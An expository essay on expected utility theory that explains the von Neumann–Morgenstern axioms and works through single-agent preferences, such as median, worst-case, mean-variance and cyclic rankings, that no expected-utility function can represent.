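# Single-agent preferences that expected utility over outcomes cannot represent

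## What must a preference satisfy to be expected utility over outcomes?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Each possible result has a number, its utility, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave the theory its modern form. It set out a few conditions on preferences that involve no numbers except probabilities, and showed that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising the average of some utility. No such utility exists for preferences that violate any of the conditions, including several that look quite sensible.

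Suppose Mira has a ticket for an open-air concert. She would most like to go and stay dry, then to stay at home, and least like to go and get soaked. Each of these is an *outcome*, a final result described as fully as the theory in use allows. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) requires the description to capture everything the agent cares about, which is hard to achieve. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. The forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, so going to the concert is a lottery with probability 0.7 of dry and 0.3 of soaked. Staying at home is a lottery with a single outcome at probability 1. The *mixture* pA + (1−p)B of lotteries A and B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. If Mira lets a fair coin decide whether she goes, she faces an even mixture of going and staying, with probability 0.35 of dry, 0.15 of soaked and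 0.5 of home.

In this theory, a preference compares lotteries two at a time, using the relation "at least as good as". One lottery is better than another if it is at least as good as the other but the reverse is not true. Two lotteries are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Mira's ordering of her three outcomes leaves most of these comparisons open. For example, it does not determine whether she should go when the chance of rain is 30%, or when it is 50%. A *utility function* determines all the comparisons. It gives each outcome x a real number u(x), and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The function represents Mira's preferences if, for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

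### The four axioms

The conditions on preference are these.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity (also called the Archimedean axiom): if A is better than B, and B than C, then some mixtures of A and C are better than B and some are worse.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

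For Mira, continuity means that some chance of rain is small enough to make the concert worth it and some chance is large enough to keep her at home. Independence is less intuitive. Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, illustrates it with a bet on a fair coin. A correct call of heads wins $10,000, a correct call of tails wins $100, and a wrong call wins $1. There is a 3% chance that the organiser has to leave on urgent business, in which case he cancels the game and sends a book as consolation. Mira can choose without knowing how much she likes the book. If the organiser leaves, her call makes no difference, and if he stays, heads is better, so she should call heads. The book corresponds to C in the axiom, and it drops out of the comparison because she gets it with the same probability whatever she calls.

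Textbooks group the axioms differently. Bonanno (2015), an introduction to game theory, treats completeness and transitivity as one axiom and adds another, monotonicity, under which a higher chance of the best outcome (and a lower chance of the worst) is always an improvement. Monotonicity follows from the four axioms above. Both lists allow the same preferences as long as the person is not indifferent among all the outcomes.

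A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms fit a function of a certain form. For expected utility with finitely many outcomes, the theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries obey all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function represents them.

### Where the numbers come from

Deriving numerical utilities from the axioms shows what a utility is. We assume that the person prefers some outcomes to others. The "p-gamble" is the lottery that yields her best outcome with probability p and her worst outcome otherwise.

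A gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better when p, the probability of the best outcome, is higher. For example, the 0.7-gamble and the 0.5-gamble share a 0.5 probability of the best outcome and a 0.3 probability of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to the best outcome in the 0.7-gamble and to the worst in the 0.5-gamble. By independence, the shared part doesn't affect which gamble is preferred, so the 0.7-gamble is better.

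Next, every outcome is exactly as good as some p-gamble. Suppose x lies strictly between the best and worst outcomes. By continuity, some p-gambles are better than x and some are worse. Since a higher p is always better, there is a threshold value of p below which the gambles are worse than x and above which they are better. If the gamble at the threshold were better than x, then by continuity some mixture of it with the worst outcome would also be better than x. But that mixture is a p-gamble below the threshold, so it must be worse than x. The same reasoning shows that the threshold gamble cannot be worse than x, so by completeness the two are equally good. Let u(x) be the threshold, with u = 1 for the best outcome and u = 0 for the worst. If Mira finds an evening at home exactly as good as a 60% chance of a dry concert with a 40% chance of a soaking, then u(home) = 0.6.

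The remaining step is averaging. The coin that decides for Mira gives her chances of 0.35 for dry, 0.15 for soaked and 0.5 for home. By independence, she can replace home with the 0.6-gamble without making the whole lottery better or worse. The dry concert now has a total probability of 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, and soaked has the rest. So the lottery is exactly as good as the 0.65-gamble, and 0.65 is also its expected utility. Bonanno does this for any finite list of outcomes, replacing them one at a time until only the best and the worst are left. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a p-gamble whose p is the lottery's expected utility, so by transitivity we can compare two lotteries by comparing their values of p.

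Utility in this sense records where someone's thresholds lie. Mira's 0.6 describes how much risk of rain she would accept, and it may or may not track how happy she is on her sofa. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) stresses that the numbers characterise decisions, do not measure well-being, and were not designed to be added up across people. With m outcomes, Bonanno needs at most m − 1 questions to find the utilities, one to rank the outcomes and one for the threshold of each outcome between the best and the worst.

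The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any number b and any a above 0, but no other function does. To see why there are no others, take two functions that both represent Mira's preferences and rescale each so that dry gets 1 and soaked gets 0. Suppose home still gets 0.6 on one and 0.5 on the other. Then the 0.6-gamble is exactly as good as home by the first function and better than home by the second, so the two functions cannot both represent her preferences.

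Utility is therefore like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, in that the choice of zero point and unit is arbitrary. Calling an outcome's utility negative, or twice another's, is meaningless. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on every admissible scale. For example, the step from home up to dry is always two thirds of the step from soaked up to home. Squaring the numbers would keep the order of the outcomes but change these ratios, which can change choices between gambles. Home would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, so Mira would set out at even odds of rain, which she had refused to do.

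### Proving that there is no utility function

The other half of the theorem says that any preference represented by expected utility satisfies the axioms. It is easy to prove, and it is the half mostly used to find counterexamples. Expected utilities are real numbers, so any two can be compared and the comparisons are transitive. If A's expected utility is above B's and B's is above C's, then the expected utility of a mixture of A and C varies continuously with p and equals B's at some point, which gives continuity. Mixing A and B with the same (1−p) share of C multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, so their ranking stays the same, which gives independence. A single violation of any axiom therefore shows that no utility function can represent the preference in this way.

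Writing each preference as an inequality with the utilities as unknowns is often quicker than checking the axioms. Bonanno works through an example in which Susan compares lotteries over three prizes, x, y and z.

| Lottery | chance of x | chance of y | chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Susan prefers A to B. Let a, b and c be her unknown utilities for x, y and z. Then 0.25b + 0.75c > 0.2a + 0.8c, which simplifies to b > 0.8a + 0.2c. The left side is the expected utility of D and the right side is that of C. So if Susan has a utility function, she must prefer D to C, and we can predict this without knowing any of her utilities.

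If Susan instead prefers C to D, then 0.8a + 0.2c > b. Her first preference gave the reverse inequality, and no values of a, b and c satisfy both, so expected utility over x, y and z cannot represent her preferences. A gives a one-quarter chance of D and B gives a one-quarter chance of C, each with a three-quarters chance of z. Susan therefore violates the independence axiom, because mixing C and D with the same chance of z reverses her preference between them.

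This method always works for a finite list of strict preferences. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Paul Gordan on linear inequalities, either some utilities fit the whole list or some weighting of the preferences makes them cancel. Susan's preferences cancel with weights of 80% and 20%. Suppose she has an 80% chance of getting A and a 20% chance of getting C, her favourite in each pair. Her overall chances are then 0.16 for x, 0.2 for y and 0.64 for z. Replacing A with B and C with D, the options she rejected, gives the same overall chances, so her two preferences together amount to preferring a lottery to itself.

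An infinite list of preferences can be inconsistent with expected utility even when every finite part of it is consistent. Suppose Mira prefers a dry concert to staying home but will not accept any risk of rain, however small. Let u(dry) = 1 and u(soaked) = 0, and let p be the probability that the concert is dry. Her refusals then require u(home) > p for every p below 1. Any finite number of these inequalities can be satisfied by a value of u(home) below 1 but close enough to it. Together they force u(home) to be at least 1, which would make home at least as good as the dry concert, contrary to her preference. Her preferences therefore violate continuity, which no finite set of her choices could reveal.

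### What exactly is missing

"This preference has no utility function" can mean more than one thing, and the differences matter for how bad the news is.

Some preferences lack even a *ranking function*, meaning a real-valued function on lotteries, of any form, that is higher for whichever lottery the person prefers. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, and their order contains no cycles. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A therefore cannot have a ranking function, and neither can a person who finds two lotteries incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Incomparability differs from a tie, which a ranking function can represent by giving both lotteries the same number. When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a ranking function always exists, because each option can be assigned the number of options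 it is at least as good as. With infinitely many options, a ranking function may not exist even if preferences are complete and transitive.

Many people who violate independence still have preferences that a function on lotteries can represent, but that function can't be an average of utilities assigned to outcomes. Suppose Mira prefers a dry concert to staying home, and staying home to getting soaked, and judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome. Her ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and we can represent it by assigning 2 to a certain dry concert, 1 to any lottery whose worst possible outcome is home, and 0 to any lottery that might leave her soaked. She is indifferent between an even mixture of dry and soaked and an even mixture of home and soaked, because either might leave her soaked. An expected utility representation would therefore need u(dry) > u(home) and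 ½u(dry) + ½u(soaked) = ½u(home) + ½u(soaked), which is impossible because the equation implies u(dry) = u(home). Someone could still program a machine to choose for her, but it would need a rule for ranking whole lotteries, because averaging numbers assigned to the three outcomes can't reproduce her ranking.

Some preferences also fit expected utility only over a different list of outcomes. Suppose Mira enjoys an evening at home when the concert has sold out, but mopes through the same evening when she has a ticket and the sky is clear. If "home" stands for both evenings, her choices can easily produce conflicting inequalities. Treating the evenings as two outcomes may remove the conflict. This is *redescription*, which removes a counterexample by counting more features, such as regret, as part of the outcome. It is often plainly right, as it is here, because Mira cares about the difference.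 But it is dangerously easy to overuse, because each new distinction adds an unknown to the inequalities. If every appearance of an outcome gets its own label, no two inequalities can ever conflict. Gustafsson concludes that without some limit on how finely one may divide outcomes, the requirements of rationality would be compatible with any sequence of choices.

### What the theorem takes for granted

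*VNM expected utility theory* names two conditions that the theorem's proof needs but the four axioms do not include. First, the agent must know the probabilities. Mira gets her 30% chance of rain from the forecast. If she knew only that it might rain, she would have no lottery to rank. (Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem removes this condition by deriving the probabilities as well as the utilities from preferences, as *There are no coherence theorems* explains.) Second, the source of the chance must not matter to the agent. Mira must value a 70% chance of a dry concert the same whether it depends on the weather or on the roll of a die.

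Fallenstein states this second condition more generally, as indifference between any two actions that give the same probabilities to the same outcomes, and calls it "not at all a mild assumption", though most presentations leave it implicit in their definitions. The definition of a lottery above does so too, because it treats a mixture of two lotteries as another list of outcomes with probabilities, so that two draws in a row count as one. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the condition an explicit axiom, called Reduction. A person who likes the suspense of a second draw violates it, and so, it seems, does a parent who wants a coin to decide which child gets the car. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their theory excluded such people. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) quotes their remark that a specific utility of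 gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level".

The restriction to finitely many prizes is partly a technical convenience. The proof above used a best and a worst outcome, and an infinite set of outcomes may have neither. The proof can be repaired as long as each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes, as in Gustafsson's version of the theory. But a lottery with infinitely many prizes may have no finite expected utility. If one prize has utility 2 and probability 1/2, the next utility 4 and probability 1/4, and so on without end, every prize adds 1 to the sum, so there is no finite average to maximise.

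A preference between two lotteries must also stay the same whatever other options are available. Fallenstein gives the example of a manager, Alice, who has settled on a bonus for Bob when another division asks her to recommend someone for a project that he would love. She needs him and does not recommend him, but then feels she owes him a larger bonus because she could have done so. Her choice between the same two bonuses has changed because of an option she turned down. Either she has no stable preference between them, or "a larger bonus after a missed chance" is a separate outcome.

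Finally, a search for preferences without a utility function does best to stay with one chooser, as the discussion so far has. Groups easily violate the axioms for reasons that don't apply to individuals. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* gives the example of an economy, which has no fixed utility function because people with different goals gain and lose money and influence in it. When fairness or bargaining among a group's members explains a violation, each member's own preferences may still satisfy the axioms. Copies of a single person raise a different problem, because they make "probability" ambiguous. Wei Dai (2009), in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, imagines that someone copies you in your sleep. You and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives A to the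 original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C, and so does the copy. From inside the room, C looks like an even gamble between A and B that you prefer to both A and B, which would violate independence. But both halves of this "gamble" happen in the same world. If the outcome is "I get vaccine A", its value depends on what the other one gets, so it has no utility of its own. If the outcome is "one of us gets A and the other gets B", button C guarantees it, and the fifty-fifty chance of being the original doesn't matter. A utility function over what happens to both of you can represent the wish for at least one working vaccine.

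## Which attitudes to risk have a utility function and which do not?

Expected utility theory can represent dislike of risk, though this is often the first objection people raise against it. The theory uses average utility, and its axioms don't require utility to be proportional to money. Someone who cared only about average money would be indifferent between $100 for sure and a 10% chance of $1,000. A 
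preference for the sure $100 fits the theory if $0 has a utility of 0, $100 a utility of 1 and $1,000 a utility of 4, since the gamble is then worth 0.4 and the sure $100 is worth 1. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same numbers for a more cautious person, who turns down even a 20% chance of £1,000 (worth 0.8) for a sure £100. Economists call a utility function like this concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

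Schwarz, the textbook's author, finds it strange to explain caution by the declining usefulness of money. One person could get less and less use out of each further dollar and still love to gamble, while another could value every dollar equally and still avoid risk. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it does not apply to the utility function, which only records how much risk a person will accept and for what return.

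### Targets and Kelly bets

Suppose a man owes $1,000 by midnight to a creditor who takes no partial payments. He would rather have a 10% chance of $1,000 than a sure $100, and $999 is no better to him than nothing. His utility function is 1 for any sum of $1,000 or more and 0 for anything less. Its expected value is the probability that he can pay, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 and the sure $100 has an expected utility of 0. The function jumps at $1,000, but he still satisfies the continuity axiom, because the axiom concerns changes in probability, not changes in money.

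Investors sometimes reason in a similar way about disasters. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek, 2026) discusses Roy's 1952 safety-first principle, under which an investor minimises the probability that her wealth ends up below a fixed floor. Her utility is 1 above the floor and 0 below it.

Repeated betting looks like a harder case. Schwarz imagines a startup that pays back ten times the investment with probability 20% and otherwise nothing. On average the money doubles, but someone who puts everything into such a startup ten times in a row goes bankrupt with a probability of about 0.9999999. A sensible investor holds most of her money back. John Kelly worked out what fraction of wealth to stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) explains that the fraction is 20% on every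 flip when betting at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For Schwarz's startup it is one ninth.

A Kelly bettor has a utility function too, the logarithm of wealth. Each round multiplies wealth by some factor, and the logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum, so over many independent rounds the average logarithmic growth per round approaches the expected logarithm of the factor. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (Abramowitz, 2025) uses the example of a fair coin that adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% of the stake, but one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, in either order, so a player who stakes all her wealth every round will probably see it shrink over time. The expected logarithm of the factor is accordingly negative, at ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6. Staking a smaller share can still be better than not betting,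 since a player who starts with $100 and stakes a quarter of her wealth each round has $101.25 after a head and a tail.

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics and objected only to the advice that all investors should follow it, according to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025). Suppose two people each make ten bets on the 60% coin. One stakes everything each time, so she ends up with 1,024 times her money if all ten flips land heads and with nothing otherwise. She averages about 6.2 times her money, although she goes broke with probability 99.4%. The other makes Kelly bets and averages about 1.5 times. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* argues against Samuelson that people with other utility functions will almost surely end up with less utility, by their own criterion, than if they had bet for growth. That is true of the all-in bettor, but she can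 answer that she cares about the average, which includes the one case in 165 where she gets rich. Her utility function is money and the Kelly bettor's is log money, so the dispute is about which utility function to have.

Kelly's rule uses the logarithm of wealth as utility, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is not a real number. A Kelly bettor will therefore refuse any gamble with any chance of leaving her with nothing, whatever the prize, and this violates continuity. Her utility function exists only if every outcome leaves her with some wealth.

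### Mean minus variance

Since Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s, portfolio theorists have often summarised an investment by its mean return and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The simplest way to combine them is to subtract the variance from the mean. An even chance of 10 or 0 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20. A sure 0 scores 0. Someone who follows this rule therefore prefers a sure 0 to a gamble that might pay 10 and cannot pay less than 0.

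She has no utility function, because her preferences require two contradictory inequalities. She prefers a sure 0 to the gamble, so u(0) > ½u(10) + ½u(0), which simplifies to u(0) > u(10). But a sure 10 scores 10, so she also prefers it to a sure 0, which requires u(10) > u(0). She violates the independence axiom, because she prefers 10 to 0 but reverses that order when each is mixed half and half with 0. Her preferences are still complete and transitive, because the score ranks all her options. They are also continuous. The score changes smoothly as the chance of 10 rises, and the gamble becomes better than a sure 0 once that chance passes 90%.

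Putting less weight on variance only moves the problem to larger prizes. If she subtracts a hundredth of the variance from the mean, an even chance of 10 or 0 scores 4.75, but an even chance of 300 or 0 scores 150 − 225 = −75.

*Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) recounts the insurance theorist Karl Borch's 1969 claim that nobody can draw indifference curves for mean and variance, whatever the formula. For a cautious investor, such a curve would connect gambles with a higher mean and more spread to equally good ones with a lower mean and less spread. An even chance of 10 or 0 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5, while an even chance of 20 or 0 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. If one curve ran through both points, the investor would be indifferent between winning 10 on heads and winning 20 on heads, with nothing on tails in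 either case. One can construct a pair like this for any two points on a rising curve.

There are two ways to reconcile ranking by mean and variance with expected utility, and both have drawbacks. The first is to choose a utility function whose average depends only on the mean and variance. *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility* concerns the result that only quadratic functions have this property. Take u(x) = x − 0.01x². Its average is the mean, minus a hundredth of the variance, minus a hundredth of the squared mean. The last term is needed for consistency with expected utility, but the function peaks at x = 50, so this investor prefers 50 to 60.

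The alternative is to restrict the gambles. If every available investment has a normal, bell-shaped distribution, ranking by mean minus variance gives the same order as ranking by the expected value of the utility function −e^(−2x). But a normal distribution always allows some chance of a loss, and a coin flip between two normal distributions is in general not normal. The even chance of 10 or 0 is therefore never available, and neither are most of the mixtures that could reveal a violation of independence. This is compatible with much of the practical success of mean–variance analysis, which can be a good approximation for an investor whose preferences over all lotteries are quite different.

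### The median

Another investor might rank lotteries by their median instead of their average. The median is the lowest amount such that she has at least a 50% chance of getting that amount or less. Baruník and colleagues prove that ranking by the median, or by any other fixed percentile, violates independence. The following example uses their construction with convenient numbers.

| Lottery | Results and chances | Median |
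|---|---|---|
| X | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Y | 0 (60%), 2 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.625 of X, 0.375 of a sure 3 | 1 (62.5%), 3 (37.5%) | 1 |
| 0.625 of Y, 0.375 of a sure 3 | 0 (37.5%), 2 (25%), 3 (37.5%) | 2 |

She prefers X to Y, but prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X. The first preference requires u(1) > 0.6u(0) + 0.4u(2). The second requires the reverse, because the chance of a 3 is the same in both mixtures and cancels when their expected utilities are compared. Her preference reverses because 0 has a probability of more than half in Y but much less than half in the mixture with Y, so the middle outcome moves up from 0 to 2.

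Continuity can fail as well, though only when a gamble's chances split exactly 50-50 between higher and lower outcomes. A 50% chance of 10, and otherwise 0, has a median of 0, while a 51% chance of 10 has a median of 10. So a sure 5 ranks above the even gamble, but mixing in any chance of a sure 10, however small, makes the gamble rank above the 5.

One attraction of the rule is that ranking by a percentile requires only the order of the outcomes, as *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) points out. Squaring all the (positive) utilities, which changed Mira's mind about the concert, would therefore leave the ranking unchanged. The median also exists when the average does not. For example, the lottery with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, whose expected utility was infinite, has a median of 2. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) finds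 that median maximisation also gives a simple explanation of why richer people put a larger share of their wealth into risky assets. But a median maximiser ignores anything that happens less than half the time, so she would take a 51% chance of $1,001 and a 49% chance of ruin over a sure $1,000.

Maximising a low percentile is a way to limit bad results, and it is close to Roy's safety-first rule. Roy's investor fixes an amount and minimises the chance of falling below it. An investor who maximises the tenth percentile fixes the chance at 10% and makes the amount as high as possible. Roy's rule has a utility function because the amount is fixed, but the percentile rule has none. Baruník and colleagues tested percentile rules on eleven investable factors, such as the market, momentum and industry portfolios. The tenth-percentile rule gave the best protection against losses and the ninetieth-percentile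 rule the highest average return, so a percentile can be a useful target for a fund manager.

A rule that many people would find prudent has the same problem: never accept more than a 5% chance of ruin, and otherwise choose the highest average. Suppose A has a 5% chance of ruin, B has no chance of ruin but a lower average, and C has a 10% chance of ruin. The rule favours A over B. But it favours a 50–50 mixture of B and C over a 50–50 mixture of A and C, because the mixture with A has a 7.5% chance of ruin, which exceeds the limit, while the mixture with B has exactly 5%.

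### The worst case

Mira's habit of judging lotteries by their worst result violated independence. With money, it also violates continuity. Suppose she can take a sure $1 or a gamble that pays $1 million with probability p and nothing otherwise. The gamble's worst result is nothing for every p below 1, so she takes the dollar even when p is 0.999999. But she prefers a sure million to a sure dollar. No utility for the dollar fits all these choices, for the same reason that none fitted an evening at home when she refused any risk of rain.

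She is indifferent between any two options with the same worst result, as she was when either gamble might leave her soaked, even if the chance of that result is tiny. If a million dollars and one dollar each had a one-in-a-million chance of turning into nothing, she would no longer care which she got. This makes the rule nearly useless in ordinary life, where almost any option has some tiny chance of ending in death. Schwarz says more generally that a decision rule should not depend on the best, the worst or the most likely result alone.

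A natural repair is to give the worst case only some of the weight. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) studies preferences that combine the worst, best and mean results, and shows that they can accommodate several patterns that expected utility cannot, including the choices in the Allais paradox. Suppose someone gives half the weight to the worst result and half to the mean. She now gladly swaps a dollar for a decent chance at a million. But a gamble between a million and nothing always scores less than $500,000, so she prefers a sure $600,000 to any such gamble, even one with a 99.9999% chance of a million. Her preferences still violate continuity, though in this example only when the sure amount is at least $500,000.

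### Rabin's theorem

Three utilities, 0, 1 and 4, were enough to represent the cautious person at the start of this section. It is much harder to find utilities that fit the same caution at every level of wealth, as Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. Many people would turn down an even gamble of losing $100 or gaining $110. Suppose someone would turn it down at every level of wealth, and that she maximises the expectation of a concave utility function of her total wealth. Then she must also turn down an even gamble of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

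The proof is mostly addition. Because she refuses the small gamble, the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100. Her utility is concave, so each dollar just below that last $100 is worth at least as much to her as each dollar in it. The next $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the last $110. This holds at every level of wealth, so utility per dollar falls by at least 1/11 with each additional $110 of wealth.

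If her next $110 is worth one unit of utility, the $110 after that is worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the one after that at most 100/121, and so on. Any gain, however large, is therefore worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units. Losing $110 lowers her utility by at least 1.1 units, losing a second $110 by at least another 1.21, and losing nine of them, or $990, by at least about 14.9 in total. She will therefore turn down an even-odds bet that risks losing $990, no matter how much she could win.

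Unlike ranking gambles by their median or worst case, this preference has a utility function, such as u(w) = −e^(−w/1000), where w is wealth in dollars. Anyone with this function satisfies all four axioms and refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth. She also refuses an even chance of losing $700 or winning the whole world economy. No concave utility function of wealth can describe an actual person who refuses the small gamble at any wealth but gladly risks $1,000 for a million.

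The argument assumes that she refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth, and *loss aversion e* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, identifies this as the key assumption. A single refusal proves very little, since a person might need her last $100 for the rent. But a similar result holds even if she does not refuse at every level. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a version in which she refuses the small gamble only while her wealth is below $300,000. At any wealth below $290,000, she must then turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million. Rich people seem to refuse small gambles too. In a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of the clients of a US bank, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down a hypothetical even gamble of losing $500 or gaining $550.

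The main reply is that people judge a small bet by what they might win or lose, not by their total wealth. If outcomes are changes in wealth, with a utility of 1 for each dollar gained and −2 for each dollar lost, the small gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45, so she refuses it at any wealth. An even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $3,000 has an expected utility of 500, so she accepts it. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) gets a similar pattern from a more elaborate model, in which the penalty for losses shrinks as the stakes grow.

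Whether this rescues expected utility depends partly on what one takes the theory to be. The four axioms hold for lotteries over changes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern never said that outcomes had to be levels of wealth. But she now treats $21,000 as a good result if she started the day with $20,000 and as a bad one if she started with $22,000, which is hard to defend if she wants money only for what it will buy.

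Giving up expected utility is not enough either if preferences are still defined over total wealth. Safra and Segal showed in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to many rival theories. Mu and colleagues go further, using the fact that nobody's wealth is certain. For any given amount, the $100/$110 gamble can leave a person below it only if she would otherwise have finished less than $100 above it, and can bring her up to it only if she would otherwise have finished within $110 below it. If her wealth is already uncertain enough, she is more likely to be in the $110 range than the $100 range, whatever the amount. The gamble then improves her chance of reaching any given amount, so anyone who prefers more money to less should accept it, cautious or not.

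The uncertainty required is modest. A standard deviation of about $1,600 or $2,000 is enough for two common bell-like distributions with fairly thick tails, and about $10,500 is enough for a normal distribution centred on $100,000, with losses stopping at zero. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. If she still turns down the gamble, either she sometimes prefers an option that gives her a worse chance of reaching every amount, or she is ignoring the rest of her money when she judges the gamble.

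The latter explanation, which economists call narrow framing, is more believable. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) models it as a shortcut for people who find it difficult to combine risks from different sources. Mu and colleagues cite a result by Rabin and Weizsäcker that narrow framers will make some set of choices that, taken together, give them a worse chance of getting at least any given amount than other choices they could have made. The only exceptions are people whose caution never varies with their wealth, such as someone with that exponential utility function, who would not risk $700 for any gain, however large.

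## Can one person's preferences run in a circle?

Expected utility can't represent the preferences of someone who ranks lotteries by their median or worst result, but she can still assign each lottery a number and pick the one with the highest. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't do this, because a ranking function f would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which would make f(A) greater than itself.

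The proof doesn't involve probability, so it covers flats and jobs as well as gambles, and it works for cycles of any length. Cyclic preferences violate the transitivity axiom. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) thought that because of such violations, utility theory could not capture many people's actual preferences "even to an approximation".

### Winning on most criteria

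Suppose Mira is looking for a flat and cares about the rent, the journey to work and the floor space.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 30 minutes | 40 m² |
| B | $1,000 | 45 minutes | 60 m² |
| C | $1,100 | 15 minutes | 50 m² |

Suppose someone compares three flats, A, B and C, on price, distance to work and size, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these criteria. A is cheaper than B and closer to work. B is cheaper than C and bigger. C is closer to work than A and bigger. So she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785, with three voters in place of the three criteria.

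Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* describes an experiment in which May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off, Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as they would if they always chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. The other 45 had transitive preferences. If the students had chosen by flipping coins, about 15 or 16 of them would have produced a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. But about half of those cycles would have run in the opposite direction, and none of the students' cycles did.

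A critic could object that counting criteria ignores how much better one flat is than another on each criterion. Suppose Mira would pay $100 a month to cut 15 minutes from her journey, and the same for another 10 m². Compared with A, flat B costs $100 more and adds 15 minutes, but its extra 20 m² exactly makes up for both. The other two pairs balance in the same way, so the flats are equally good and the critic would reject all three of her preferences. Mira might reply that she has no such exchange rates, but then it is unclear why two small advantages should outweigh a large one. Her count also depends on how she writes her list. If she lists the bedroom and living room separately instead of total floor space, and both are bigger in B, then A and B tie at two criteria each.

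Mira's count and the critic's sum are both examples of what Fishburn calls additive difference representations. The person converts the difference between two options on each criterion into points, then adds up the points. Let a unit be $100, 15 minutes or 10 m². Each pair of flats then sets two one-unit advantages against one two-unit advantage. If a two-unit advantage earns less than twice the points of a one-unit advantage, Mira goes round the circle as before. If it earns more than twice as many, she goes round in the opposite direction, preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. There is no cycle only if it earns exactly twice as many.

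### Choosing the likely winner

Three six-sided dice each pay the number rolled, in dollars. Red has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, Green has 1, 6 and 8, and Blue has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Rolling any two of the dice therefore has nine equally likely results. Red beats Green in five of the nine, because its 9 beats all of Green's numbers and its 2 and 4 each beat 1. Green beats Blue in five, because its 8 beats all of Blue's numbers and its 6 beats 3 and 5. Blue beats Red in five, because its 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4, and its 3 beats 2.

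Someone who always takes the die more likely to pay more therefore has preferences that run in a circle, although each die pays $5 on average. She chooses by her chance of doing better than the die she turns down. A critic would answer that she is only paid for the die she takes, so it shouldn't matter what the other one would have shown. Her rule also gives no more weight to beating the other die by $8 than to beating it by $1.

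Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula published this paradox in 1959. With three independent gambles, the lowest of the three winning probabilities can be at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, defend the rule with an example in which winning is what matters. A fund manager rewards a broker for picking the portfolio that earns more. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B yields $3 million for sure, and C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who assumed transitivity and picked A over C would lower her chance of the reward.

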